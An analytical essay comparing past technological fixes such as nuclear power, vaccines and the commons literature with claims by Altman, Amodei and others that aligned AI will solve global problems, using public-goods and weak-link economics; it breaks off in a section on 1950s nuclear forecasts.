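# What past technological fixes suggest about claims that aligned AI will solve global problems

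## The technological fix and the claim about aligned AI

A technological fix is a technology that people use to solve or reduce a social problem without first changing anyone's behaviour. Nuclear power, high-yielding crops and classroom machines all raised hopes of this kind in the twentieth century, and artificial intelligence (AI) now raises larger ones. In "The Intelligence Age", a September 2024 essay quoted by Siegler on the technology site Spyglass, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "astounding triumphs", including "fixing the climate", will "eventually become commonplace". Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, hopes in his late 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* for "the defeat of most diseases" and for billions of people to leave poverty within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving. Puri (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Everyone Rich and Provide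 Better Healthcare*, reported Musk's prediction that AI and robots could bring high incomes to everyone.

The claim is usually conditional on the AI being aligned, which means that it pursues the goals it should. Much of the research on AI safety is about whether anyone can meet that condition. Even if someone does, it is an open question which of the promised benefits would follow from the AI alone and which would also require laws, budgets and agreements. Earlier technologies are useful evidence because their promoters made similar promises and enough time has passed to check them.

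### Weinberg's definition

Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the phrase "technological fix" in the 1960s, but *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) traces the idea to Technocracy Inc., an interwar American group that wanted engineers to take over the work of politicians and economists. Its spokesman, Howard Scott, liked to tell a story about streetcar passengers who hurt themselves falling from crowded running boards. In the story, laws, policing and public education did little good, and engineers then prevented the falls by building streetcars without outside platforms.

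Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, defined a technological fix as one that either eliminates the original problem "without requiring a change in the individual's social attitudes", or alters the problem enough "to make its resolution more feasible". Under the second part of this definition, an invention that leaves a problem in place but makes it cheaper or less contentious to deal with still counts as a fix, so a fair test has to measure how much of the problem went away.

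Weinberg preferred engineering to persuasion because it requires fewer decisions. He argued that a social problem exists because many people each behave in a way that harms society, and that the traditional remedy is to persuade them all to change, for example by having fewer babies or driving more carefully. A technical project involves "many fewer individual decisions". Weinberg wrote that once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was relatively simple. Contraception is the essay's clearest example. A woman on the pill must decide to take it every day, whereas a woman who accepts an intra-uterine device decides once. Weinberg also borrowed the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's point that safer cars would cut road deaths sooner than a campaign to teach everyone to drive well.

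Other examples fit the definition less well. Weinberg credited mass production with making poverty tractable and the hydrogen bomb with coming nearest to a fix for war, and expected cheap nuclear energy to provide water for the world's dry coasts within ten to twenty years. But Weinberg was franker about the weaknesses of fixes than the essay's reputation suggests. Weinberg called the peace of the hydrogen bomb "metastable", a physics term for a state that lasts only until something disturbs it, and admitted that fixes tend to "replace one social problem with another". By the end, Weinberg had conceded the critics' main point, writing that "Technology will never replace social engineering", where social engineering means changing behaviour through law, education and organisation. Technology would give the reformer more options and "buy time".

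Weinberg also agreed with the critics that putting a fix into effect "requires a positive social action", which somewhat weakens the argument from fewer decisions. Inventing a thing may take few decisions, but getting people to use it can take many. Roosevelt's order was enough for the atomic bomb because the government that paid for it was also its only user. The intra-uterine device had millions of potential users, and Weinberg conceded that it dealt with only part of the problem in places where a man's standing rose with the number of his children.

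Later critics went further and objected to relying on technological fixes even where they work. Johnston reports that the philosopher Arne Naess thought such fixes favour the status quo, since their designers take present ways of life as given and frame the problem narrowly to suit. Alan Drengson, another philosopher, argued that a short-term fix can hide the source of a larger problem. Whether fixes work is a separate, more factual question. Johnston notes that Weinberg was cautious about feasibility when writing for social scientists and optimistic when speaking to engineering graduates, which is worth remembering when reading any forecast of this type.

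### Capability, institutions and two kinds of problem

A technology's capability is what it can technically do, whoever uses it and for whatever end. Its users have to arrange the institutions, which are the rules and organisations that decide who must do what, who pays and what happens to those who refuse. Examples include a tax office and a treaty with inspectors.

Some problems are capability-bound, meaning that they persist mainly because nobody knows how to solve them or can do so affordably. Alzheimer's disease is one, since researchers still do not understand its cause well enough to prevent it. Other problems are coordination-bound, meaning that people know the remedy but the parties who must act do not gain enough by acting alone. One example is smog in Los Angeles, which Weinberg discusses. Every driver adds a little to it, and no driver can clear the air by leaving the car at home.

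Most large problems are partly technical and partly social, and the balance can change. If a clean car becomes cheaper than a dirty one, drivers will buy it for their own reasons, and part of the problem no longer requires coordination. Weinberg saw this conversion as central to the technological fix. In a 1966 letter that Johnston quotes, he told the Harvard dean Harvey Brooks that the "neat trick" was to convert social problems into technological ones. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how many problems can be converted this way.

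### Three strengths of the claim

People who expect AI to solve the world's problems expect different things from it. The most modest version of the claim is that AI will supply the missing inventions. Altman's line about the climate fits this version, at least on a charitable reading. In the passage that Siegler quotes, he reasons that nearly limitless intelligence will generate great ideas and abundant energy will make them happen. His 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity* repeats the argument, adding that given abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else". Weinberg's critics would have treated good governance as a main condition, not a parenthetical one. If the climate is partly a coordination-bound problem, good governance is one of the things in short supply, and neither ideas nor energy will automatically produce it.

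A stronger version of the claim holds that AI will also get its inventions adopted. Musk's prediction depends on this, because people whose work has lost its market value can receive a high income only through some arrangement for sharing. Puri notes that Musk regards the transition and the fair distribution of the benefits as uncertain. Altman has become more cautious about adoption. Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an August 2026 interview, reports that he had expected a quick upheaval in the software industry after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, but now says he underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. Companies' purchasing, their procedures and their employees' habits had changed more slowly than the technology. Altman said he still copied and pasted and kept to-do lists by hand, although OpenAI's own agent, Codex, could do this for him. A seller of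 AI has little reason to invent such a story, so it deserves some weight. However, it covers only three years and mostly office work, and it cannot settle how fast adoption would go once AI does the organising and persuading as well.

The strongest version of the claim is that AI makes other causes not worth working on now. This question has practical consequences for effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. In *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, Albert (2025) asks why anyone who expects superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would spend money on "issues that will likely all be solved by AI", provided that the AI is aligned. These issues include global health, pandemics and animal welfare, and Albert would like more of the movement's resources to go to alignment. A reader replied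 that even if AI were certain to end all disease in five years, many children would die of malaria before then, and donations could save some of them. Albert agreed that this would hold if the good outcome were certain, and said the post had been unclear because it both assumed alignment and warned of catastrophe.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI safety, has made a milder argument about which problem to take on first. Issawiki's *AI will solve everything argument against AI safety* quotes his explanation for working on AI safety instead of biological safety. He reasons that people who removed all biological risk would still face the risk from AI, while people who removed the risk from AI would have very powerful AI systems that they could "probably" use to fix the other risks too. This doesn't imply that work on biological risk is useless, and it assumes that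 no other disaster will happen before the AI is ready. Tallinn also describes a more reckless inference, that the benefits are large enough to justify gambling everyone's life on AI turning out well. He does not believe it, though he would not give it a probability of zero.

In *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?*, Clatterbuck and arvomm (2025) give the fullest reply to the strongest version of the claim. They ask its supporters to explain how aligned AI would solve the problems. Before an invention comes into general use, it needs hardware, energy and data, and it has to work with older systems. Law, politics and culture can then hold it up further. If an aligned AI obeys the law and the law forbids the efficient solution, someone still has to get the law changed. Their main example is factory farming. AI might find a way to make cultured meat at a fraction of the price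 of ordinary meat, but they expect the factories to take years to build, and companies that profit from livestock will have AI too.

A reader challenged the point about factories, arguing that with AI-designed processes and plenty of capital, firms could build many plants at once, perhaps within a couple of years. The reply in the thread accepted this and focused instead on whether law and taste would let people switch. Another reader proposed a compromise, in which AI lowers the value of other work by 50 to 90 per cent without destroying it. The reply was that no single discount would fit all work, because AI can also make present work more valuable. For instance, controls on the ingredients of biological weapons matter more once AI has spread the knowledge of how to make the weapons.

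### *Machines of Loving Grace*

Amodei's essay is detailed, and he says where his optimism ends. He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is more intelligent than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work unsupervised for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what could happen over the next five to ten years, if all goes well, in five areas: physical health, mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning.

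The method comes from economics. An air force with too few planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Planes are then the limiting factor, the input in shortest supply, which caps the result however plentiful the other inputs are. Once intelligence is plentiful, something else will be scarce, and Amodei lists five candidates:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments that build on one another have to run in sequence.
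- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead in a chaotic system than people can today.
- Constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the conduct of governments. Amodei's examples of technologies that work well but have had much less effect than they might are nuclear power, supersonic flight and "even elevators".
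- Physical laws.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time as AI finds ways around them. An AI might develop laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments, or help improve the clinical trial system.

Amodei is most confident about biology. He estimates that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the field's progress. His main example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A few researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many could have come sooner. Scientists had known of the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Amodei infers that talent is scarce and that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He thinks the gain could be larger,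 even 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, but doubts that a century's worth could fit into a single year, because some experiments take a fixed time and must be done in sequence. The results he predicts include a fall of 95 per cent or more in cancer and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

Amodei presents all this as educated guesswork, and the inference has a gap. CRISPR is a success picked out in hindsight, and the argument omits ideas that looked just as promising but failed in the laboratory. Those failures might show that experiments were the scarcer input. On adoption, however, Amodei has a good reason to treat medicine as a special case, because although drugs take too long to develop, people generally get to use them once they exist.

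Amodei is "not as confident" about growth and inequality as about invention, because economies are complex and full of human constraints, and because poor countries often have corrupt or weak institutions. Income per head is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is growth of 20 per cent a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income in five to ten years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and about $12,400 after ten, so only the later date is consistent with his growth figure. Amodei also expects AI to make remedies for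 climate change far cheaper and so weaken many of the objections to them, though he grants that technology is not the only obstacle.

Like Weinberg, Amodei prefers remedies that need few decisions. A malaria vaccine that works after one dose is easier to distribute than a treatment for every infection, and a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population by itself, could wipe out the mosquitoes with "one or a few centralized actions". But Amodei also observes that individuals eventually adopt most health and consumer technologies, and that the technologies in real trouble, like nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. This is in tension with Weinberg's rule. A single decision is simple when a president can make it in wartime, but one that needs the consent of a parliament, or of every country where the mosquito lives, may be harder to obtain than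 a million separate purchases.

Amodei sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to advance peace and democracy structurally, as it does health. Both sides of a conflict can use AI, which is also likely to improve propaganda and surveillance. The essay proposes a political response, in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of advanced chips, build a military lead, and share the benefits of AI with countries that support it. Amodei also imagines AI doing some of the work of institutions, by helping judges to be impartial or making sure that citizens receive all the public services they are legally entitled to. Reactors and seeds could not have done that, but Amodei is far less confident of these ideas than of the predictions about biology. On work, Amodei expects that the present economic system will at some point "no longer make sense" and does not claim to know what should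 replace it.

Amodei draws parallels with the older fixes. He writes that better crops could amount to a "second Green Revolution", the first being the spread of high-yielding varieties in the twentieth century. He calls the coalition's offer to other countries "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s to share civilian nuclear technology. He also uses nuclear power as an example of a good technology that society held back. Johnston's list of forecasts for Atoms for Peace includes desalinated sea water to irrigate deserts, irradiated food that would not spoil, and cheap electricity to lift whole economies.

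### Aligned with whom

"Aligned AI" has two main senses, and people who claim that it will solve global problems often switch between them. Intent alignment means the AI does what the people directing it want. Benevolent alignment means it acts for the good of everyone, regardless of who built or directs it.

A commenter on Albert's post asked whose interests a solved alignment problem would serve: Elon Musk's, Vladimir Putin's, Google's, or those of the public as a democracy would determine them. The commenter added that nobody has managed to align governments and corporations with humanity either. Albert replied that the goal should be to align AI with humanity as a whole, and that aligning it with one small group would probably be harder, since values change over time and the members of any organisation come to disagree as it grows. These are conjectures, and Albert concedes that some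 of them could also support the opposite view.

Even if an AI is benevolent, it remains to be decided whose good counts. Clatterbuck and arvomm point out that an AI that followed the preferences most people reveal today would have no reason to end factory farming and might make it larger and more profitable. They think only a "morally perfected" AI would set out to abolish it.

The difference matters most for coordination-bound problems. With intent alignment, each party to a dispute over fishing or emissions has more capable help but may still gain too little by acting alone. Amodei's doubt about peace assumes AI of this kind, which can help both the "good guys" and the "bad guys". A benevolent AI would refuse to help an aggressor, but that protects people only if every powerful system is benevolent. Rival governments would have to agree on this and keep to the agreement, which is itself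 a coordination problem. A benevolent AI would also have to work within institutions. Amodei writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get results, so it would have to wait for clinical trials and votes, or persuade people to change the rules.

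## Theory: which problems a better technology can solve

### Problems with no technical solution

Two years after Weinberg's essay, the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in *Science* that some problems have no technical solution. He defined a technical solution as one requiring "a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Tragedy of the commons*). He borrowed the idea from Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, two former government advisers who had concluded that science could not stop both sides in the nuclear arms race from becoming less secure. Hardin's simplest example was noughts and crosses, where no amount of research can guarantee a win against an opponent who understands the game.

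Garrett Hardin's main example was a pasture open to all, which he took from a nineteenth-century pamphlet by the economist William Forster Lloyd. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, while all the herders share the damage to the grass. Each herder therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. A faster-growing grass would feed a larger herd for a while, but the herders would still have no reason to stop adding animals.

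Hardin was mainly concerned with population growth, which he thought only coercion could stop. But the average number of children per woman has fallen by more than half worldwide since 1968, and outside China governments mostly did not force the change. Children became more expensive to raise, girls stayed at school for longer and contraception improved. Hardin had treated parents' reasons for having children as fixed. Before putting a problem in his class of those with no technical solution, it is worth asking whether an invention or a change in circumstances could alter what people gain from the behaviour that causes it.

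The political scientist Elinor Ostrom raised a different objection, that the users of a commons often govern it well. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes many cases. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a sixteenth-century rule let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots, then moved along one place each day so everyone had a turn at the best ones. Hardin later accepted that his argument applied only to an unmanaged commons.

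Ostrom's cases weaken Hardin's pessimism more than his logic. The villagers and fishers escaped the trap by agreeing on rules and keeping to them, which is a change of behaviour and so not a technical solution. They also knew who had a right to use the commons, could see who was cheating and could punish cheats easily, advantages that countries rarely have. Barrett (1999), an economist who studies treaties, compares many international commons problems to the prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Where the players have no authority above them, as among states, cooperation may not last.

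### Three rules for a technological fix

Hardin described problems that technology cannot solve. In 2008 two researchers on science policy, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, published three rules in *Nature* for recognising the problems that it can. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, gives them in full. In short, a technology is likely to fix a social problem if:

- the technology itself embodies most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution;
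- people can judge its effects by clear criteria that few of them dispute;
- research can concentrate on improving a standardised technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson compared vaccinating children with teaching them to read. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, an account from Sarewitz's university, they thought vaccines work reliably because a vaccine deals with almost all the variables that matter for preventing the disease, so it succeeds even in what they called "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". Its benefits are hard to dispute, and researchers have been improving the same basic device for more than two centuries. No method of teaching reading has won lasting or widespread acceptance, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective over a century. Applying knowledge about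 reading depends on teachers' training, incentives and the organisation of schools, and any of these can fail.

The rule about clear criteria is partly about institutions. Sarewitz and Nelson argued that when a benefit is obvious, doctors, parents, school districts, insurers and manufacturers can coordinate without settling their other disagreements. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, quotes their remark that a successful fix lets people "maintain the diversity of values and interests" that blocks other remedies. Pielke also notes that success can weaken this advantage. The United States had almost 58,000 cases of polio in a single year in the early 1950s and none in 2000, so most parents there have never seen the disease. Whether they vaccinate may depend more on trust in public health than on anything they can observe.

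A sceptic could reply that the rules only summarise what vaccines have in common with other known successes. The rule about a standardised core is especially open to this objection, because every core was new once. Sarewitz and Nelson themselves, quoted in ASU News, say the first vaccine came from "empiricism guided by folk wisdom", not from basic research. In the 1790s there was no core to improve. The rule may help predict which technologies will keep improving, but it can't predict when someone will invent a new one. This limits its use for judging AI, since Amodei's hopes for biology rest largely on discovering new techniques more often.

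*A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* (Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, 2016) tries to make the rules precise. It concludes that satisfying them doesn't guarantee progress, because research always involves surprises, and isn't necessary for it either. Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery while breaking at least two of the rules, with no body of theory to guide him and no standard core to work from. The paper recommends using the rules to discard unpromising routes, then pursuing several of the remaining ones in parallel.

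To apply the screen, experts score how well a technology satisfies each of the three rules, from 0 to 1. A formula turns each score, p, into a degree of confidence. For a cautious decision-maker, the formula is 3p² − 2p³, which rises slowly at first and faster once the evidence has built up. The overall rating is the cube root of the product of the three confidences, so a zero on any rule makes the whole rating zero. Almudi and colleagues call this the veto axiom.

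They tried the screen on the nineteenth-century dye industry. They gave natural dyes 0.2 for cause and effect, 0.2 for a standard core and 0.5 for clear testing, because dyers worked by local trial and error without knowing the chemistry. They gave synthetic dyes 0.8 on all three. The cautious formula rates natural dyes at 0.18 and synthetic dyes at 0.90. A second formula, for someone impatient to try anything new, rates them at 0.37 and 0.87. With a pass mark of 0.5, only synthetic dyes pass under both formulas, and natural dyes fail under both.

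This example illustrates the screen more than it tests it, because the people who gave the scores knew which dyes had won. The veto could also have rejected the battery, one of the most useful inventions of its period, since an expert in the 1790s who gave Volta's work a zero for theory would have given it a zero overall. The screen seems likely to make its mistakes about the most original work.

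Forecasts are better evidence, and two are available. Hill reports that Sarewitz and Nelson applied their rules to climate change in 2008 and recommended research on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. The price of solar panels then fell by roughly 90% over the next 15 years, while air capture still removes only a tiny fraction of annual emissions. Almudi and colleagues rated five large-scale ways to store electricity, including batteries, flywheels and pumped water, and found none promising enough to guarantee a solution. They thought one or two might deserve support, with "medium-low" promise. Utilities now install many batteries to cover a few hours of demand, though not to store summer solar power for winter. Two forecasts are too few to discredit the rules, and governments spent far more on subsidising solar power than on air capture.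 Still, neither forecast suggests that the rules can predict which technologies will succeed.

The forecast about air capture also shows that the rules leave out who has a reason to pay. Air capture does well on the rules about cause and criteria, because it acts directly on the cause of warming and anyone can measure the tonnes removed. But the owner of an air capture machine bears the whole cost of a benefit spread over the entire world, whereas a vaccine protects the child who receives it and a solar panel produces electricity that its owner can use or sell.

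### How contributions to a public good combine

A public good is a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out two other possibilities in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. The amount may be set by the smallest contribution, as when people on a low island each build a stretch of sea wall and the lowest stretch lets in the flood. Or it may be set by the largest, as with defence against an asteroid, where one successful interception protects everyone. Barrett (2007) sorts global public goods in much the same way and adds other types, including goods that depend on states agreeing not to do something.

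An example with ten identical countries shows how much the type matters. The first case is a sum, and the Richmond Fed's example of one is cutting greenhouse gases. Each unit a country contributes costs it 4 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. The unit is therefore worth 10 to the world, but the country that provides it loses 3. The table shows what happens as the technology gets cheaper, if each country can contribute one unit or nothing.

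| Cost of a unit | Provider's own gain from its unit | Payoff to each country if all ten contribute | Payoff to a country that holds back while nine contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | −1 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | 9.1 | 9 |

Halving the cost from 4 to 2 does not change what a selfish country will do. A country still loses by contributing, whatever the others do, so nobody contributes and everyone ends up with zero. The better technology only raises what each country would gain if all of them contributed, from 6 to 8. If the cost falls below 1, a country gains from its own unit and will contribute even if no other country does.

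In the same example, the problem can be capability-bound at one price and coordination-bound at another. If a unit costs more than 10, it is not worth providing even for the ten countries together, so they need a better technology before an agreement would help. If it costs between 1 and 10, they need an agreement, and below 1 they need neither. Research that cuts the cost from 12 to 4 is real progress, but the countries still won't provide the unit without an agreement. The range of costs in which an agreement is necessary grows with the number of countries. With 200 countries, it would run from 1 to 200.

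Within that range, a cheaper technology can still make an agreement easier to enforce, which is roughly what Weinberg had in mind when he counted making a problem easier to resolve as a fix. The penalty for breaking a treaty has to be larger than the country's loss from contributing, and that loss is 3 when the unit costs 4 but only 1 when it costs 2. Repetition can also help. Suppose the countries choose again every year, and all stop contributing for good as soon as one of them holds back. If the unit costs c, a country that holds back gains c − 1 this year and loses 10 − c in every later year. Contributing is then worthwhile for any country that values next year's payoff at (c − 1)/9 or more of this year's. This threshold is a third when the unit costs 4 and a ninth when it costs 2. The threat to stop contributing may not be credible, however, because the countries that carry it out also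 give up their own gains.

Real countries also differ in size and exposure. A country that gains 3 from each unit would start contributing once the cost fell below 3, well before the others. As the cost falls, countries therefore start contributing one after another, and some progress is possible without a treaty.

Now suppose the result depends on the smallest contribution. Each country again gets 10 if all ten contribute a unit, but nothing if even one does not. At a cost of 4, a country that trusts the others to contribute gains 6 by contributing too, so it has no reason to free-ride. But if one country is unable or unwilling to contribute, the other nine spend 36 between them for no result, and they will not spend it again. Cutting the cost to 2, or even to 0.5, does not help them if the tenth country still refuses.

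If the tenth country is merely too poor, the other nine can buy its unit for about 0.44 each. An unwilling country is harder to deal with because it can hold out for a large share of what the others stand to gain, and a government that objects on religious or political grounds may refuse any payment. Smallpox eradication also depended on the country that did the least. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* notes that success required the active cooperation of every country. The last case of endemic smallpox was in Somalia in 1977. Rich countries gained too, because they could stop giving a costly and sometimes dangerous vaccine, but they could not stop safely while the disease was still spreading anywhere.

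When only the largest contribution counts, it serves every country and further contributions add nothing. If ten identical countries each get a benefit of 1 from a unit that costs 4, none will provide it unless some of them share the cost. But if one country has more to lose and so gets a benefit of 5, it will pay the 4 by itself without a treaty, and the other nine will benefit for free. Each fall in the cost makes it more likely that at least one country will have enough at stake to pay alone, although countries may waste time waiting for one another to act.

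AI Impacts (2016), a research group, lists knowledge among the goods that depend on the single best effort. One laboratory's discovery is enough for everyone if the laboratory publishes it or others can copy it. The claim that AI will supply missing inventions is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that it will also get them adopted. A single country or company with a very capable AI could find a cheaper way to make steel without emissions. But emissions would still depend on how many steelmakers used the new method, which might still cost more than making steel with coal.

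A technology can also change the type of good that a problem calls for. AI Impacts classes geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) as another good that needs only one effort, whereas cutting emissions depends on the sum of all countries' efforts. A country that suffered badly from heat could spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere without anyone else's agreement. Other countries might prefer a different temperature, or fear for their rainfall, and would then want an agreement to restrain that country.

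### When better technology makes restraint harder

Some public goods require countries to refrain from doing something, which Barrett calls mutual restraint. AI Impacts gives nuclear non-proliferation as an example, and says that many countries have strong reasons of their own to keep a nuclear deterrent. Better technology can make problems of this kind worse.

Improving a technology can create a coordination-bound problem. Suppose each of the ten countries could build a weapon that makes every country, including its owner, worse off by 1. If owning the weapon is worth only 0.5, nobody builds it. If engineers improve it until owning it is worth 4, each country gains 3 by building one, whatever the others do. Once all ten have built one, each has gained 4 and lost 10, so the improvement has left everyone worse off by 6. Similarly, sonar and larger nets increase what a fishing fleet gains by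 taking more than its share.

Other inventions make restraint easier by making rules easier to enforce. A cheap detector that reveals a hidden weapons test lowers the expected gain from cheating, as long as someone is willing to punish the cheat. On the treeless plains of the American West, barbed wire let settlers fence off land that had been open to all. This dealt with Hardin's problem for the people who got the land, but it didn't help those who lost access to it, and the fences depended on courts that recognised them.

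In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones extends the worry about restraint to AI. He argues that an economy in which every part depends on the others will benefit from AI slowly but may suffer from it quickly, because damage to a single part can do great harm. Someone with an AI that is superhuman at software engineering might use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Protection against such attacks often depends on the weakest defence, since an intruder needs only one badly defended laboratory. If defenders and attackers have the same AI, the outcome depends on the laboratory that is slowest to install its defences.

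### Limiting factors

Economists have a standard way of calculating how much a shortage like those on Amodei's list would matter. Suppose that a result, Y, depends equally on two inputs. X might be technical capability, and Z the institutions that put it to use. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can take the place of the other. At zero they work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is infinite, either one will do. The general formula is

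Y = [½X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

With σ at 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1 and the formula simplifies to the harmonic mean:

Y = 2 / (1/X + 1/Z).

As X grows, 1/X shrinks towards zero, and Y approaches 2Z.

| X | Y when Z is 1 | Y when Z is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.92 |
| infinite | 2 | 4 |

Raising X from 1 to 10 nearly doubles the result, and all further increases together add less than a tenth. With X at 100, doubling Z adds far more than making X infinite would. It also adds more than it did when X was scarce, when doubling Z added only a third. On these assumptions, abundant intelligence makes work on the other input more valuable, which counts against the argument that people should leave everything except alignment until later.

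Hirshleifer's sum and minimum are extremes of the same formula. The result approaches the smaller input as σ goes to zero, and the average of the inputs, which is half their sum, as σ goes to infinity. Most real problems probably lie between these extremes.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They treat production as a large set of tasks that all need doing, and call the scarce ones weak links. If AI infinitely raised productivity in tasks that now account for a share s of spending, output would be (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)) times its present level. With s and σ both at 0.5, this gives 2, the limit in the table. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so with the same σ, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti put the cognitive work that an AI could do from a computer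 at a third of the economy. Using a lower σ of 0.3, they report that making this work infinitely productive would raise output by 18 per cent (the formula gives 19).

These gains look small for infinite productivity, and they depend heavily on σ. Infinite productivity in cognitive work would raise output by 50 per cent if σ were 0.5 and more than triple it if σ were 0.75. If σ were 1, the gain would have no limit. Jones and Tonetti rely partly on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which centre on about 0.3 in one survey. They also rely on the share of business income paid to computers, which fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent even as computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace everything else, that share should have risen. But the figures end before most of the recent spending on AI, so they may not apply to it.

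The longer record also fits the idea of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises Jones's observation that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. These inventions may still have been important, because growth might have faded without them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950, American business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its later productivity growth, even if existing machines had improved as fast as they did. That estimate is fragile because they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks had become automated and when,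 a step they call heroic. If the true pace of automation was half as fast, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Their projections differ widely. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth nears 10 per cent by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. Even a few such tasks would limit the gains. With σ at 0.3, making 95 per cent of tasks infinitely productive would multiply output by about 3.6, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5 per cent.

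People who expect faster growth generally accept this arithmetic but dispute that the second input will stay scarce. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in the model a single stock of ideas improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas firms have a strong incentive to aim research at whichever task is holding them up. He would also add digital workers to the model, because their number could grow as fast as investment allows. He concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts robots that match a typical human at general physical work by about 2030. On that view, σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and growth could be at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, about three times the rate in Jones and Tonetti's faster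 case. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once the last weak links have gone, so the disagreement is mostly about dates.

The objection is mathematically sound. If AI raises X to 100 and also raises Z from 1 to 10, the harmonic mean is 18.2 instead of 1.98. But both replies concern economic output, and the weak links they address are mainly shortages of labour and ideas. Conversable Economist notes that organisational and political change can also be a limiting factor, and more workers do not necessarily bring it about.

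AI may be able to do much of the work that institutions do. It could draft a fishing treaty, count each fleet's catch from satellite images and calculate the quotas. Experiments in public administration give some evidence of how far such help can go. The treaty also needs the consent of governments, including those whose fleets profit from overfishing. An AI might persuade them, or find a bargain that leaves each of them better off. But an AI that serves one of those governments might equally help it get around the quota.

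## Forecasts compared with outcomes: nuclear power and Weinberg's list of 1966

Anyone can check a forecast with a date and a number. Many such forecasts were made about nuclear power, because governments were planning power grids and uranium supplies decades ahead. Weinberg's 1966 essay adds others about water, births, road deaths and war.

### "Too cheap to meter"

The best-known forecast has no number and only a loose date. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". Defenders of the nuclear industry later argued that he meant fusion, which joins light atoms and has yet to power a grid, rather than fission, which splits heavy atoms and is used in all commercial reactors. Strauss had not named a power source, and the AEC's fusion programme was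 still secret.

Thomas Wellock, a historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports in the commission's *Too Cheap to Meter* that Strauss's papers contain no evidence for the fusion reading. The speech was about fission. When reporters asked Strauss a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, he repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". A year later, when he made the fusion programme public, he called fusion power a very distant prospect.

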